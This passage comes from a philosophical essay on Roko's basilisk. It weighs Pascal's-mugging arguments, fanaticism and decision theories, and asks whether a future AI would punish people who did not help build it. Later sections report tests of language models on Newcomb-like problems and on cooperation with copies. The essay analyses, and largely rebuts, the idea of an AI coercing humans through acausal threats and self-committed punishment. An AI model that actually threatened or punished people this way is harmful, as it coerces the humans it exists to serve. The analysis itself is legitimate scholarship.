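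Diderot replied that an imam could reason in the same way. Several religions promise eternal happiness to their own followers and deny it to others, and one can imagine a god who admits only atheists to heaven. If every option carries some chance of an infinite reward, all of them have the same infinite expected value, and the calculation no longer favours Christianity. A similar objection applies to the basilisk, since an AI could instead punish those who helped.

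Some defenders of Pascal answer that gods who offer only modest rewards can be ignored, which leaves few serious rivals. Similarly, an AI that would fine people for helping can't offset one that would torture them for refusing. But an AI that tortures helpers is no harder to imagine than one that tortures non-helpers, so this reply removes only the mild rivals. Pascal thought the many-gods objection was lazy and told doubters to look at the religions in detail. That is reasonable advice, and following it here means asking what evidence would make one of these AIs more likely than the other.

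### Do the opposite possibilities cancel?

Two probabilities may differ even if we can't say which is larger. Someone who takes the basilisk seriously can give reasons to think it is more likely than its opposite. An AI can achieve most goals only if it exists, so AIs may tend to approve of their own creation and of the people who contributed to it. Builders choose an AI's goals, and they would be unlikely to design one that tortures builders. The basilisk is also much better known than its opposite, so a future AI or its makers might be more likely to copy it.

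These reasons are weaker than they look. By the time an AI can punish people, it has already been built, so it is unclear why it would still care who helped. Builders would not want an AI that tortures them, but most would not want one that tortures their friends and neighbours either. Courts regularly punish people for endangering others and very rarely for failing to donate to a project, so an AI that had absorbed human ideas about blame might be more likely to punish people who rushed to build something dangerous than people who did not help.

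It is unclear what would count as helping. Roko's AI favoured people who gave money to reduce existential risk, while the AI in popular versions favours people who speed up its creation. Work on safety might delay that creation. Two rival AIs could also each punish the other's supporters.

Still, the woman may feel that the odds slightly favour helping. Suppose she is 51% confident that the AI that punishes non-helpers is 1% more likely than the other one, and 49% confident that it is 1% less likely. The average gap in probability is then 0.02% of one in a million. With the numbers used above, helping prevents an expected harm of 200 units but makes her 10,000 units worse off, so she should refuse. If the punishment were a hundred times worse, helping would prevent an expected harm of 20,000 units, and she should help. The many-gods objection therefore works well against a punishment of fixed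 size but badly against someone who is free to imagine worse and worse punishments, because any imbalance is then enough to justify helping.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2007 post called *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the number in the threat, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many 3s in it.

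Nobody could write this number out in full, but a short computer program can specify it. The usual formal versions of Occam's razor base a hypothesis's initial probability on the length of the shortest program that describes it, halving the probability for each extra binary digit. So a few extra symbols can make the threat vastly worse but only somewhat less likely. If the victim multiplies the harm by its probability, the expected harm is enormous, and she pays.

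Yudkowsky argued that the many-gods reply works against Pascal because infinities are all alike and easy to cancel. With finite numbers, the probabilities on the two sides would have to match exactly, because any difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would determine the choice. He did not think anyone should pay, but he worried that an AI built to follow the formula would have no sense of absurdity to stop it. He admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

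One commenter objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. He pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might also trigger a catastrophe in some outer universe, and nobody refrains from typing it. Another replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance. That is a fair reply about muggers, although a man who makes an outrageous claim to get money is not a typical speaker. It does not apply to the basilisk, because no AI has told the woman anything. She has only other people's speculation about what an AI might want, and she has to imagine both the threat and its size herself.

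*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue, with promises in place of threats. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back ten times that amount the next day. Pascal refuses because he sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the amount. Pascal refuses again, because he thinks a promise of 20,000 livres is much less likely to be kept than a promise of 100.

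The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension. He asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will use them to keep *any* promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this answer, the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal hands it over because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one to him.

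Pascal loses because of the order of the questions. While the mugger was offering money, Pascal's credence fell as the offer rose. The mugger does not object to this, as Baumann (2009) remarks in *Counting on numbers*. But once Pascal has given a fixed credence to "he will keep any promise whatever", that credence no longer falls as the offer rises, and the mugger can pick a number large enough to outweigh it. Someone who grants a one-in-a-million chance of an AI that "can do anything to me" makes the same mistake if she then fills in the punishment from her imagination.

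*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) presents the mugging as a threat of astronomical punishment, which is closer to the basilisk than Bostrom's offer of a reward. The mugger threatens an AI that cares only about making paperclips, saying he will eradicate paperclips throughout the universe. The AI would pay even if it gave the threat a probability of only about 10⁻¹². The paper suggests that such an AI might change its own goals so that paying was never worthwhile. People can't do this, but they can adopt a policy of refusing all blackmail. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, argues that this policy solves the problem of a mugger who makes threats, but not of one who offers rewards, as Bostrom's does. The policy also doesn't protect people from an AI that would punish them whether or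 not threats worked on them, and the direct wager allows for such an AI.

### The case for fanaticism

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of something vast can outweigh a certainty of something modest. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is a larger finite value V such that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or spend it on speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but he argues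 that rejecting fanaticism is worse.

The basic reason is a chain of small steps. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good trade. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years, which works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night.

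They point out that the same chain can be built with suffering. This version applies directly to the basilisk. A certain year of misery is better than a 99.9% chance of ten years, which is better than a 99.8% chance of a hundred. If each prospect in the chain is better than the next, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then a certain year of misery is better than a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of misery for 10^50,000 years. Anyone who agrees with each step should be willing to suffer for a year to escape a punishment that will almost certainly never come.

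There are three ways to respond. One can accept the conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. One can reject a step, which they call timidity, by saying that at some point a tenfold increase in suffering does not outweigh a 0.1% reduction in its probability. Or one can deny that "better than" is transitive, an option they leave to other writers.

### What it costs to refuse

One way to be timid is to put a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose that no punishment, however long, could be worse than a billion units for the woman. Avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of it is then worth at most 1,000 units, so she should not give up 10,000 to help. This works only if the limit is below 10 billion units, which is a million times what she would give up by helping.

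Beckstead and Thomas doubt that suffering has such a limit, because another year of a bad life doesn't seem to become less bad as the years add up. The limit would also make people oddly careless about the worst outcomes. Say 10,000 years of torture already brings the woman to 99.9% of the limit. She would then prefer a 50% chance of 10⁸⁰ years to a 50.1% chance of 10,000 years, since the longer torture is hardly any worse and slightly less likely. If the limit applies to the world as a whole, the importance of preventing torture on Earth could also depend on how much suffering there has been in distant galaxies, even though nobody here can affect it.

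Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714, and some philosophers still defend it. If the woman ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000, she can dismiss the one-in-a-million basilisk. But which outcomes she can ignore depends on how she divides up the possibilities. "An AI harms me" may be likely enough to count even if each particular way of being harmed is not, and every outcome falls below the threshold if she describes it in enough detail.

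Beckstead and Thomas fix the rule by ignoring the most extreme outcomes at either end of a gamble, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The woman then no longer has to worry about how she describes the outcomes. But the cutoff is still sharp. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a risk of 1.1 in 100,000 counts in full, and a bad enough punishment at that probability still outweighs any certain loss. Small risks also add up across people. If ten million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of death, about ten of them will die.

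The remaining answer concerns probabilities rather than values. It accepts that a chance of 1 in 10²¹ could matter and denies that a rational person would keep her credence fixed while the punishment grew. Suppose her credence falls with the square of the harm, so that a punishment ten times worse is a hundred times less likely:

| Harm D | Difference in her risk | Expected harm that helping prevents |
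|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹³ | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 |

Imagining a worse punishment now weakens the wager. There is some reason to give harsher punishments lower credence, because they would use more of the AI's resources and because someone making up a threat can easily add zeros. But the credence has to fall *faster* than the harm rises. If it only kept pace, helping would prevent an expected 1,000,000 units in every row. As the first row shows, this answer also doesn't defeat a wager with a moderate D. Answering that wager requires arguing that one in a million is too high, or that the opposite possibilities cancel.

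So steep a fall is hard to justify in general. Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability of any hypothesis that requires a great deal of computation. This would block the mugger's argument, but it would also make it more likely that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies. He called the idea a hack and doubted that it was true. Falling credence still seems the most natural of the three answers for the basilisk, since people made up the harm and there is no independent evidence that it could reach any particular size.

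### What it costs to accept

Fanaticism also leads to a problem. Consider a gamble that pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite because each possible prize adds 1. By that measure, the gamble is better than any prize it could pay, so someone who had just won a prize would give it up to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility.

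They also show that a reckless person should give up any finite good for the smallest chance of an infinite one. By the same reasoning, someone reckless about suffering should accept any finite suffering to avoid the smallest chance of suffering for ever. For the woman, an everlasting punishment would then outweigh everything else she might care about. But she also cannot rule out an everlasting punishment if she helps. Both options then have an infinitely bad expected utility, so the simple calculation no longer ranks them, which is the same problem that many possible gods raise for Pascal's wager.

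Wilkinson gives a reason not to trust the feeling that tiny chances don't matter: people's intuitions about small risks can be badly wrong. In experiments he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a good point, but people's estimates of how likely something is can be unreliable too. Wilkinson also notes that people overestimate the probability of things that come to mind easily, and torture by a vengeful machine comes to mind very easily once someone has described it.

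In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values become huge, and that people may then set it aside. Most people probably do respond to a mugger this way. But he leaves them to judge when the tool has broken, and someone who sets it aside whenever she dislikes the answer isn't really using it.

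Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for possible mistakes in his own expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would protect him in future. It would help the woman a good deal. Suppose she estimates that the AI that punishes non-helpers is 5 percentage points more likely than its opposite, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that her estimate reflects anything real. If it doesn't, she considers the two equally likely. Her expected gap then shrinks to 0.05%, and helping prevents an expected 500 units, far less than the 10,000 it costs. As with the earlier adjustments, a large enough D would still make helping worthwhile, unless she also trusts her estimates less as the numbers grow.

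Even a convinced fanatic has little reason to serve the basilisk in particular. Fanaticism implies that tiny chances of vast outcomes can dominate a decision, and many actions offer such chances. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour describes a mugger who relies on plausible claims about the long-term future instead of magic. The mugger cites research on existential risk and the small probability that an everyday act affects the whole future of humanity. Someone who wants to spend 10,000 units on a long shot should compare the basilisk with projects like preventing extinction, where the stakes are also enormous and it is much clearer whether her contribution would help or hurt. The wager ignores these alternatives because it compares helping only with doing nothing.

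### When the AI needs many helpers

So far the woman has made her choice alone. But building a superintelligence would take many people's work and money, and whether any one of them should help depends on what the others do. Suppose that 100 people know of the basilisk, and that a punishing AI will come into existence only if at least 10 of them help. It will then punish everyone who did not help. Each person who helps loses 10,000 units, each person punished loses 10¹² units, and all 100 people are certain of this.

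| | 10 or more of the others help | 9 or fewer of the others help |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| She refuses | −10¹² | 0 |

If all 100 people help, nobody gains by stopping alone, because the other 99 are enough to create the AI, and it would punish the one who stopped. If nobody helps, nobody gains by starting alone, because that person would pay 10,000 units for protection from an AI that doesn't exist. Both outcomes are therefore stable. But if everyone helps, their payments create the danger they are paying to avoid, whereas if nobody helps, they keep their money and there is no AI to punish them.

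An arrangement with exactly 10 helpers would not last. Any of the 10 could stop, which would prevent the AI and save her 10,000 units, while each of the other 90 would want to join. The two stable arrangements are the same for any required number from 1 to 99. But if the AI needs all 100, everyone helping is no longer stable, since any one person can safely prevent the AI by refusing.

Everyone prefers that nobody helps, but fear can undermine this arrangement. Let q be the woman's credence that at least 10 of the others will help. Her expected loss from refusing is q × 10¹², so she should help if q is above only 1 in 100 million. A harsh enough punishment could therefore lead people to help purely because they suspect that others will, which I think is the best argument for the wager.

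The threshold for q is so low only because everyone in the example is certain what the AI will do. Suppose instead that, if enough people help, the resulting AI's probability of punishing non-helpers is only one in a million higher than its probability of punishing helpers. She should then help only if q is above 1%. If the gap is one in 100 million, as in the earlier case where the opposite AI was 1% less likely, helping never leaves her better off, even if she is certain that the others will help.

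She may also care what happens to other people. If exactly 9 others help, her own help creates the AI, and it tortures the 90 who refused. Let r be her credence that exactly 9 others help. If the AI is again sure to punish, and she counts other people's suffering equally with her own, she should help only if (q − 90r) × 10¹² is more than 10,000. So if r is at least a ninetieth of q, helping does more harm than good.

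People already work on AI for reasons unrelated to the basilisk, so the number of helpers is unlikely to fall to zero. But they can avoid this outcome without all stopping, as long as nobody builds an AI that tortures people for having failed to help. Hardly anyone would want to build one except out of fear that somebody else will. Burneko complains that the basilisk ignores the possibility of people deciding together. More exactly, each of the 100 has a reason to help only while she expects enough of the others to help.

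## Would the AI have any reason to punish once it exists?

Unlike the wager, Roko's argument needs a reason why a benevolent AI would punish anyone. Suppose that the AI now exists and can tell from its records that the woman knew about it and did not help. Punishing her would mean a loss of k to the AI, measured in whatever it values. For an AI that cares only about its own projects, k is some energy and computing time, while for a benevolent AI it also includes her suffering. Either AI therefore has a reason to punish her only if it gains something in return.

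### After the fact

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) gains nothing by punishing someone who refused to help create it, because the punishment cannot change her refusal or anyone else's decision about whether to help. An AI that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also gains nothing once it has read her file, because punishing her is no longer evidence about what she did. Before it reads the file, however, it may have a reason to set itself to punish her if she refused. Suppose her help increases the AI's utility by 1,000 and punishing her reduces it by 1. Suppose also that the AI thinks there is an 11% chance that she helped if it is the kind of AI that punishes refusers, and a 10% chance otherwise. Setting itself to punish refusers has an expected utility of 0.11 × 1,000 − 0.89 × 1 = 109.11, while setting itself to spare everyone has an expected utility of 100. If it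 then reads that she refused, punishing her has a utility of −1 and sparing her has a utility of 0, so it would want to call off the punishment.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar reversal in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, because she knows that if she saw the million she would take both boxes, and that the predictor would foresee this and leave one empty. An AI that follows EDT could likewise arrange its punishments, but only before it looked at the records and learned who had helped. An AI that learned about the world from human records would probably know too much by the time it could consider the question.

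### Parfit's hitchhiker

An AI with no taste for cruelty would have a reason to punish the woman after reading her file only if it chose updatelessly, which means following the policy that looked best before it had its present evidence. The usual example in favour of choosing this way is from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a man is dying in the desert when a driver offers him a lift to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't make him pay then, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Being left to die would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

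Once he is in the city, a follower of CDT keeps his money, since paying would achieve nothing more. A follower of EDT keeps it too, because he already knows that he is safe. Each can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. The two policies look like this from the desert:

- paying on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
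- keeping the money: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Paying is the better policy if the driver predicts correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. Someone who chooses updatelessly therefore pays her, even though by then giving up the $1,000 gains him nothing. LessWrong's entry on the problem describes the payment as a sacrifice that comes after the benefit.

The counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, is harder to accept. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives a woman $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100). She now knows that she will not get the $10,000, but under updateless choice she should still pay.

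Punishing someone who refused to help is more like paying this predictor than like paying the driver. The hitchhiker pays the person who saved his life, so gratitude and honesty also count in favour of paying. The AI would be spending k on someone who gave it nothing in response to its threat. So someone who is sure that the hitchhiker should pay can still doubt that the AI should punish.

### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

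These three theories differ from CDT in what an agent imagines changing when comparing options. A follower of CDT imagines changing only her act and whatever it causes. As Soares and Fallenstein explain it, a follower of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, published in 2010, imagines her decision algorithm producing a different output, which also changes the output of anything else running the same algorithm. Someone playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself therefore compares "we both cooperate" with "we both defect", and cooperates. LessWrong's article on the basilisk adds that both players must be using the theory and both must know this.

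Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines this idea with choosing a whole policy, which is a list of what to do in response to each thing the agent might observe. The agent picks the best policy without taking its actual observations into account, then does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing this way, because one of the available policies is to respond to each observation as an ordinary agent would.

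Functional decision theory is the most recent of the three. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending it, presents it as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Its followers treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares write it next to CDT in almost the same form:

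CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(act = a), x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E is expected value, V is the value of the outcome, and x is what the agent has observed. P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is a map of what depends on what, including what depends on the result of a calculation. FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets stands for the result of the agent's own reasoning, as it appears in her model of the world.

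Under CDT, an agent treats the observation x as settled, while under functional decision theory x only identifies which question she is answering, such as "what do I do on seeing a full box?" A follower of functional decision theory therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even while she is looking at the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a predictor who foresaw it and probably left the closed box empty. She doesn't believe that her choice affects the past.

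Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the chooser to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, although no signal passes between them. Functional decision theory counts only correlations like this one, which arise because both sides perform the same computation. In the standard "smoking lesion" puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. On the usual reading, a follower of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, but a follower of functional decision theory smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and would be there whatever she concluded.

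The theory is incomplete because nobody has a general method for working out the map G when its links are logical. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the subject. Critics also reject the theory's advice. *On Functional Decision Theory*, for example, defends taking both of the transparent boxes. But suppose the AI follows the theory anyway.

### When a policy of punishing pays

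The AI reads that the woman refused, and considers what its procedure should output in response to such a file. Let h1 be the chance that a person helps if the AI's real policy is to punish refusers, and h0 the chance if it is not. Let B be the value of her help to the AI. If the output is "punish", the AI gets B with probability h1, and otherwise it has to spend k. If the output is "spare", it gets B with probability h0 and spends nothing. So punishing is the better policy only if

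h1 × B − (1 − h1) × k > h0 × B

which is the same as

(h1 − h0) × B > (1 − h1) × k

The left side is the value of the extra help, and the right side is the resources the AI can expect to use punishing people who refuse despite the threat.

B is again 1,000 and k is 1. If h1 and h0 are both 10%, the threat brings in no extra help, and the AI loses an average of 0.90 units per person by carrying it out. If h1 is 11% instead, the AI gains 10 units per person from the extra help and loses 0.89 by punishing, so the policy benefits it. Among a million people, the AI would gain 10,000 extra helpers and punish 890,000 people.

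The lowest h1 at which the policy breaks even is h0 + (1 − h0) × k / (B + k). With B = 1,000 and h0 = 10%, this gives:

| Cost to the AI of punishing one person (k) | Break-even value of h1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.09% |
| 10 | 10.89% |
| 100 | 18.2% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Punishing people might take only a trivial share of a superintelligence's resources. If so, the AI would need to change the mind of only about one person in 1,100 for punishment to be worthwhile. This is the strongest point in favour of Roko's argument, and it defeats the common objection that an AI would never waste resources on punishment.

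But punishment is a small loss to the AI only if the AI is indifferent to suffering, and Roko's AI was supposed to be benevolent. If it cares about the woman's suffering as much as she does, her torture belongs in k, and k may be far larger than B. Roko could reply that B is enormous too, because an earlier arrival saves lives. About two people die every second, so someone whose donation brings the AI forward by one second saves about two lives. But if the threat raises the share of such donors from 10% to 11%, the AI saves one life for about every 45 people it tortures. For a better ratio, people would have to be much more responsive to the threat, or each donation would have to bring the AI forward by much more.

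The AI could also offer rewards. If it loses r by rewarding each helper, a policy of rewarding is worthwhile when (h1 − h0) × B > h1 × r. Under this policy the AI has to reward only the people who help, whereas to carry out a threat it has to punish everyone who doesn't. If 11% of people help and the AI loses 1 unit for each reward or punishment, it loses 0.11 units per person by rewarding and 0.89 by punishing. A benevolent AI might enjoy giving rewards, in which case r would be negative. The AI would have a reason to prefer threats only if fear motivated people much more than hope did.

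A threat can also backfire. Roko himself responded to the possibility of a punishing AI by siding with the mob with pitchforks. If enough people react like that, h1 will be lower than h0. If h1 is 9%, the AI loses 10 units of help per person and spends another 0.91 on punishment.

### Knowing the AI's real policy

Both h1 and h0 depend on what the AI will actually do. Suppose one person in ten helps after reading frightening articles about the basilisk. The articles would have been the same whatever the AI's policy, so those people help in either case. The AI gets an average of 100 units per person if it spares everyone and 99.1 if it punishes those who didn't help. It benefits from people's fear of punishment but has no reason to carry the punishment out.

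Yudkowsky made this objection on Reddit in 2014, in a passage that LessWrong's article reproduces. He began with the more obvious objection that an AI gains nothing by following through, and conceded that it rests on CDT. Many people think two rational agents could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and most of their reasons for thinking so also cast doubt on the obvious objection. His other objections survive even if CDT is wrong:

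- To cooperate in this way, agents need to know a great deal about each other, even when both of them want to succeed. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed by a future AI even by deliberately trying.
- The AI would much prefer people to believe in the punishment without its having to spend anything on it. This is like the prisoner's dilemma, where the best result for a player is that the other cooperates while he defects.

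He allowed that two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other, both eager to cooperate, might get past these obstacles, but he saw no reason for a human to make that effort just to give a blackmailer a motive. He also wrote that he was withholding some further obstacles in case somebody found a way around the ones he had described. Since nobody else can evaluate the obstacles he withheld, they add little to his case.

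The two objections are closely connected. The AI can hope to be believed without punishing anyone only because the woman can't read its policy. If she could, she would see that the AI was not going to punish her, so it couldn't bluff.

Defenders of the basilisk can reply that she may only need to read the policy very slightly better than chance. Let t be the chance that she concludes the AI will punish refusers when it really will, and f the chance that she concludes this when it won't. Suppose this conclusion raises her chance of helping by 50 percentage points. Then h1 − h0 = (t − f) × 0.5. With B = 1,000, k = 1 and h0 = 10%, punishing is worthwhile for the AI once t is about 0.18 percentage points above f.

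The reply is right that rough predictions can matter. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether their AI will cooperate with them, the AI faces a problem like Newcomb's. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the output of a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes is still good evidence of what another calculator will show.

But a prediction can be accurate without depending on what it predicts. A barometer stuck on "fair" is right on most days in a desert, but nobody learns anything from it. Someone who is certain that no AI will ever punish her may well be right, but t and f are both zero for her. For someone who is certain that it will punish her, both are 100%. The AI gains nothing by punishing either person. The programmers in Soares and Fallenstein's example know the inner workings of their AI, whereas the woman is thinking about a machine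 that nobody has designed yet.

The woman may be able to work out the AI's policy without seeing its code. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species could independently arrive at the same decision theory, just as they could independently discover arithmetic. If careful reasoning about threats always led to the same answer, she could reach it too. This is a better reply, because it explains how a person could be sensitive to the policy of something that doesn't exist. But the answer depends on B and k, and so on the AI's goals and abilities, which she can't learn from decision theory alone. It also depends on how well people can predict the AI. If they can't, an AI of this kind gains nothing by punishing them, so it won't. A woman who knows she can't predict superintelligences well should therefore conclude that it has no reason to punish her.

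The AI could apply the inequality to each group separately, sparing everyone who was unable to detect its policy and punishing only the few who were able to. Roko reasoned similarly when he warned that people who had considered his argument were in the most danger. But thinking about the AI for months doesn't make a person able to detect its policy, and if she would have been just as frightened of an AI that was never going to punish anyone, her fear gives it no motive to punish. Someone who could detect the policy could also decide to ignore it, which would make h1 equal to h0 again.

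Even a real correlation between punishing AIs and helpful people may not give the AI a reason to punish, because both could have the same cause. A culture that believes in harsh retribution, for example, might raise people who are easily frightened into helping and also build vengeful machines. An AI that follows EDT and hasn't yet looked at the records could count this correlation in favour of punishing. Under functional decision theory, the correlation is no reason to punish, as in the smoking lesion problem, because the people's upbringing would be the same whatever the AI concluded.

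### Committing in advance

An AI that starts out following CDT might rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider one that is about to be copied and will then play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If it doesn't rewrite itself, both will defect and it will get a payoff of 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before the copying, the copy will inherit the change and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite. After the copying, CDT recommends against the rewrite, because changing one of them no longer affects the other.

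In general, a follower of CDT has reason to change itself to do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the change, but not in ones that have already begun. The woman made her decision, and any guess about the AI that informed it, before the AI existed. The AI can't affect that decision by rewriting itself to punish her, and doing so would commit it to spending k. So a CDT agent would not make itself punish people for what they did before its creation. It might well make itself punish people who defy it afterwards, if they can see that it has made this change. That would be dangerous, but it is ordinary deterrence and gives nobody a reason to help now.

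Human builders are in a different position because they exist while people are still deciding. A company could announce that its AI will punish everyone who refuses to invest, and publish the code to prove it. People could read about the policy and respond strongly to it. This would be extortion by the company, with no acausal influence involved, and people could respond as they would to any other extortionist, for instance by calling the police or shutting the project down.

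The builders would also have trouble making the threat credible. Like the AI, they would do best if people believed the threat and it was never carried out, so they might quietly delete the punishment code once they had the money. If they left it in, a superintelligence that followed CDT and could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove it, unless it valued punishment for its own sake. The builders would therefore have to give it that value. Such an AI is a real possibility to consider in the wager, but it isn't the benevolent one that Roko described.

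Perhaps builders are more likely to make an AI updateless for harmless reasons, such as wanting it to keep its promises. Soares and Fallenstein note that someone writing an agent to play against its own copy shouldn't give it CDT. An updateless AI might then adopt a policy of punishment that nobody intended. This would also depend on which beliefs it starts from. If they already include the woman's refusal, choosing a policy is much the same as choosing after reading her file. Only an AI that reasons from a standpoint before her decision can count her help as something its policy might still bring about.

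### What current AI systems say

Nobody can test how a superintelligence would choose, but researchers have put Newcomb-like questions to existing language models. In December 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models that were more capable in general and better at reasoning about decision theory were more likely to take one box. In June 2025 *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that all the leading models favoured one box. A forum post from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, summarised the 2024 result, repeated the 2025 test with newer models and added the smoking lesion problem. The newer models took one box and chose to smoke, the combination that functional decision theory recommends.

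*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger test called DTBench. It has 407 questions with correct answers about Newcomb-like situations, and 130 more about which choices a model favours. The AI model Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives one-boxing as an example of what the other 130 cover. A model can therefore know almost perfectly what each decision theory recommends, but that doesn't show which one it would follow.

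Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, taking ten answers at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even against a player it was told was 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven of ten answers, but never at 100%. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. The models' choices were clearly linked to what they had been told about the other player, but they were probably not all applying a decision theory consistently. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, from its tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

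Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing, while a lone defector got 2 points and the player it exploited lost 1. The training compared 16 answers at a time and reinforced those that would score above the group's average when played against the others. If 8 of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator scores about −0.07 on average and a defector about 1.07. The training therefore reinforces defecting, even though the copies would score higher if they all cooperated than if they all defected.

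After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On the 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 of its answers changed from EDT to CDT and 2 changed the other way. The same experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. However, both models were trained on a great deal of human writing about decision theory, and the Kimi experiment suggests that different training could have produced a different answer.

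These tests also provide little evidence about the kind of choice that matters for the basilisk. An AI that follows EDT takes one box and cooperates with its copy, but spares the woman once it has read her file. To learn whether a model might punish her, researchers would have to ask about cases where it has already seen the outcome and acting on the earlier policy can only leave it worse off. DTBench contains few such questions. Emery Cooper, one of its makers, went through 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, leaving out some that she considered confounded, and found only two where ordinary EDT and its updateless version give different answers.

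Even a superintelligence that followed functional decision theory would have to weigh the extra help against what it would lose by punishing. If people in the past could not tell what its policy would be, a policy of punishing would not have gained it any extra help, so under the same theory it should leave them alone.

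## Can a choice matter through what it does not cause?

Roko's AI would punish the woman because it thinks its choice is linked to hers, although it can no longer cause her to do anything. Many philosophers deny that such a link is ever a reason to act. If they are right, the acausal threat fails even if the woman can predict the AI perfectly.

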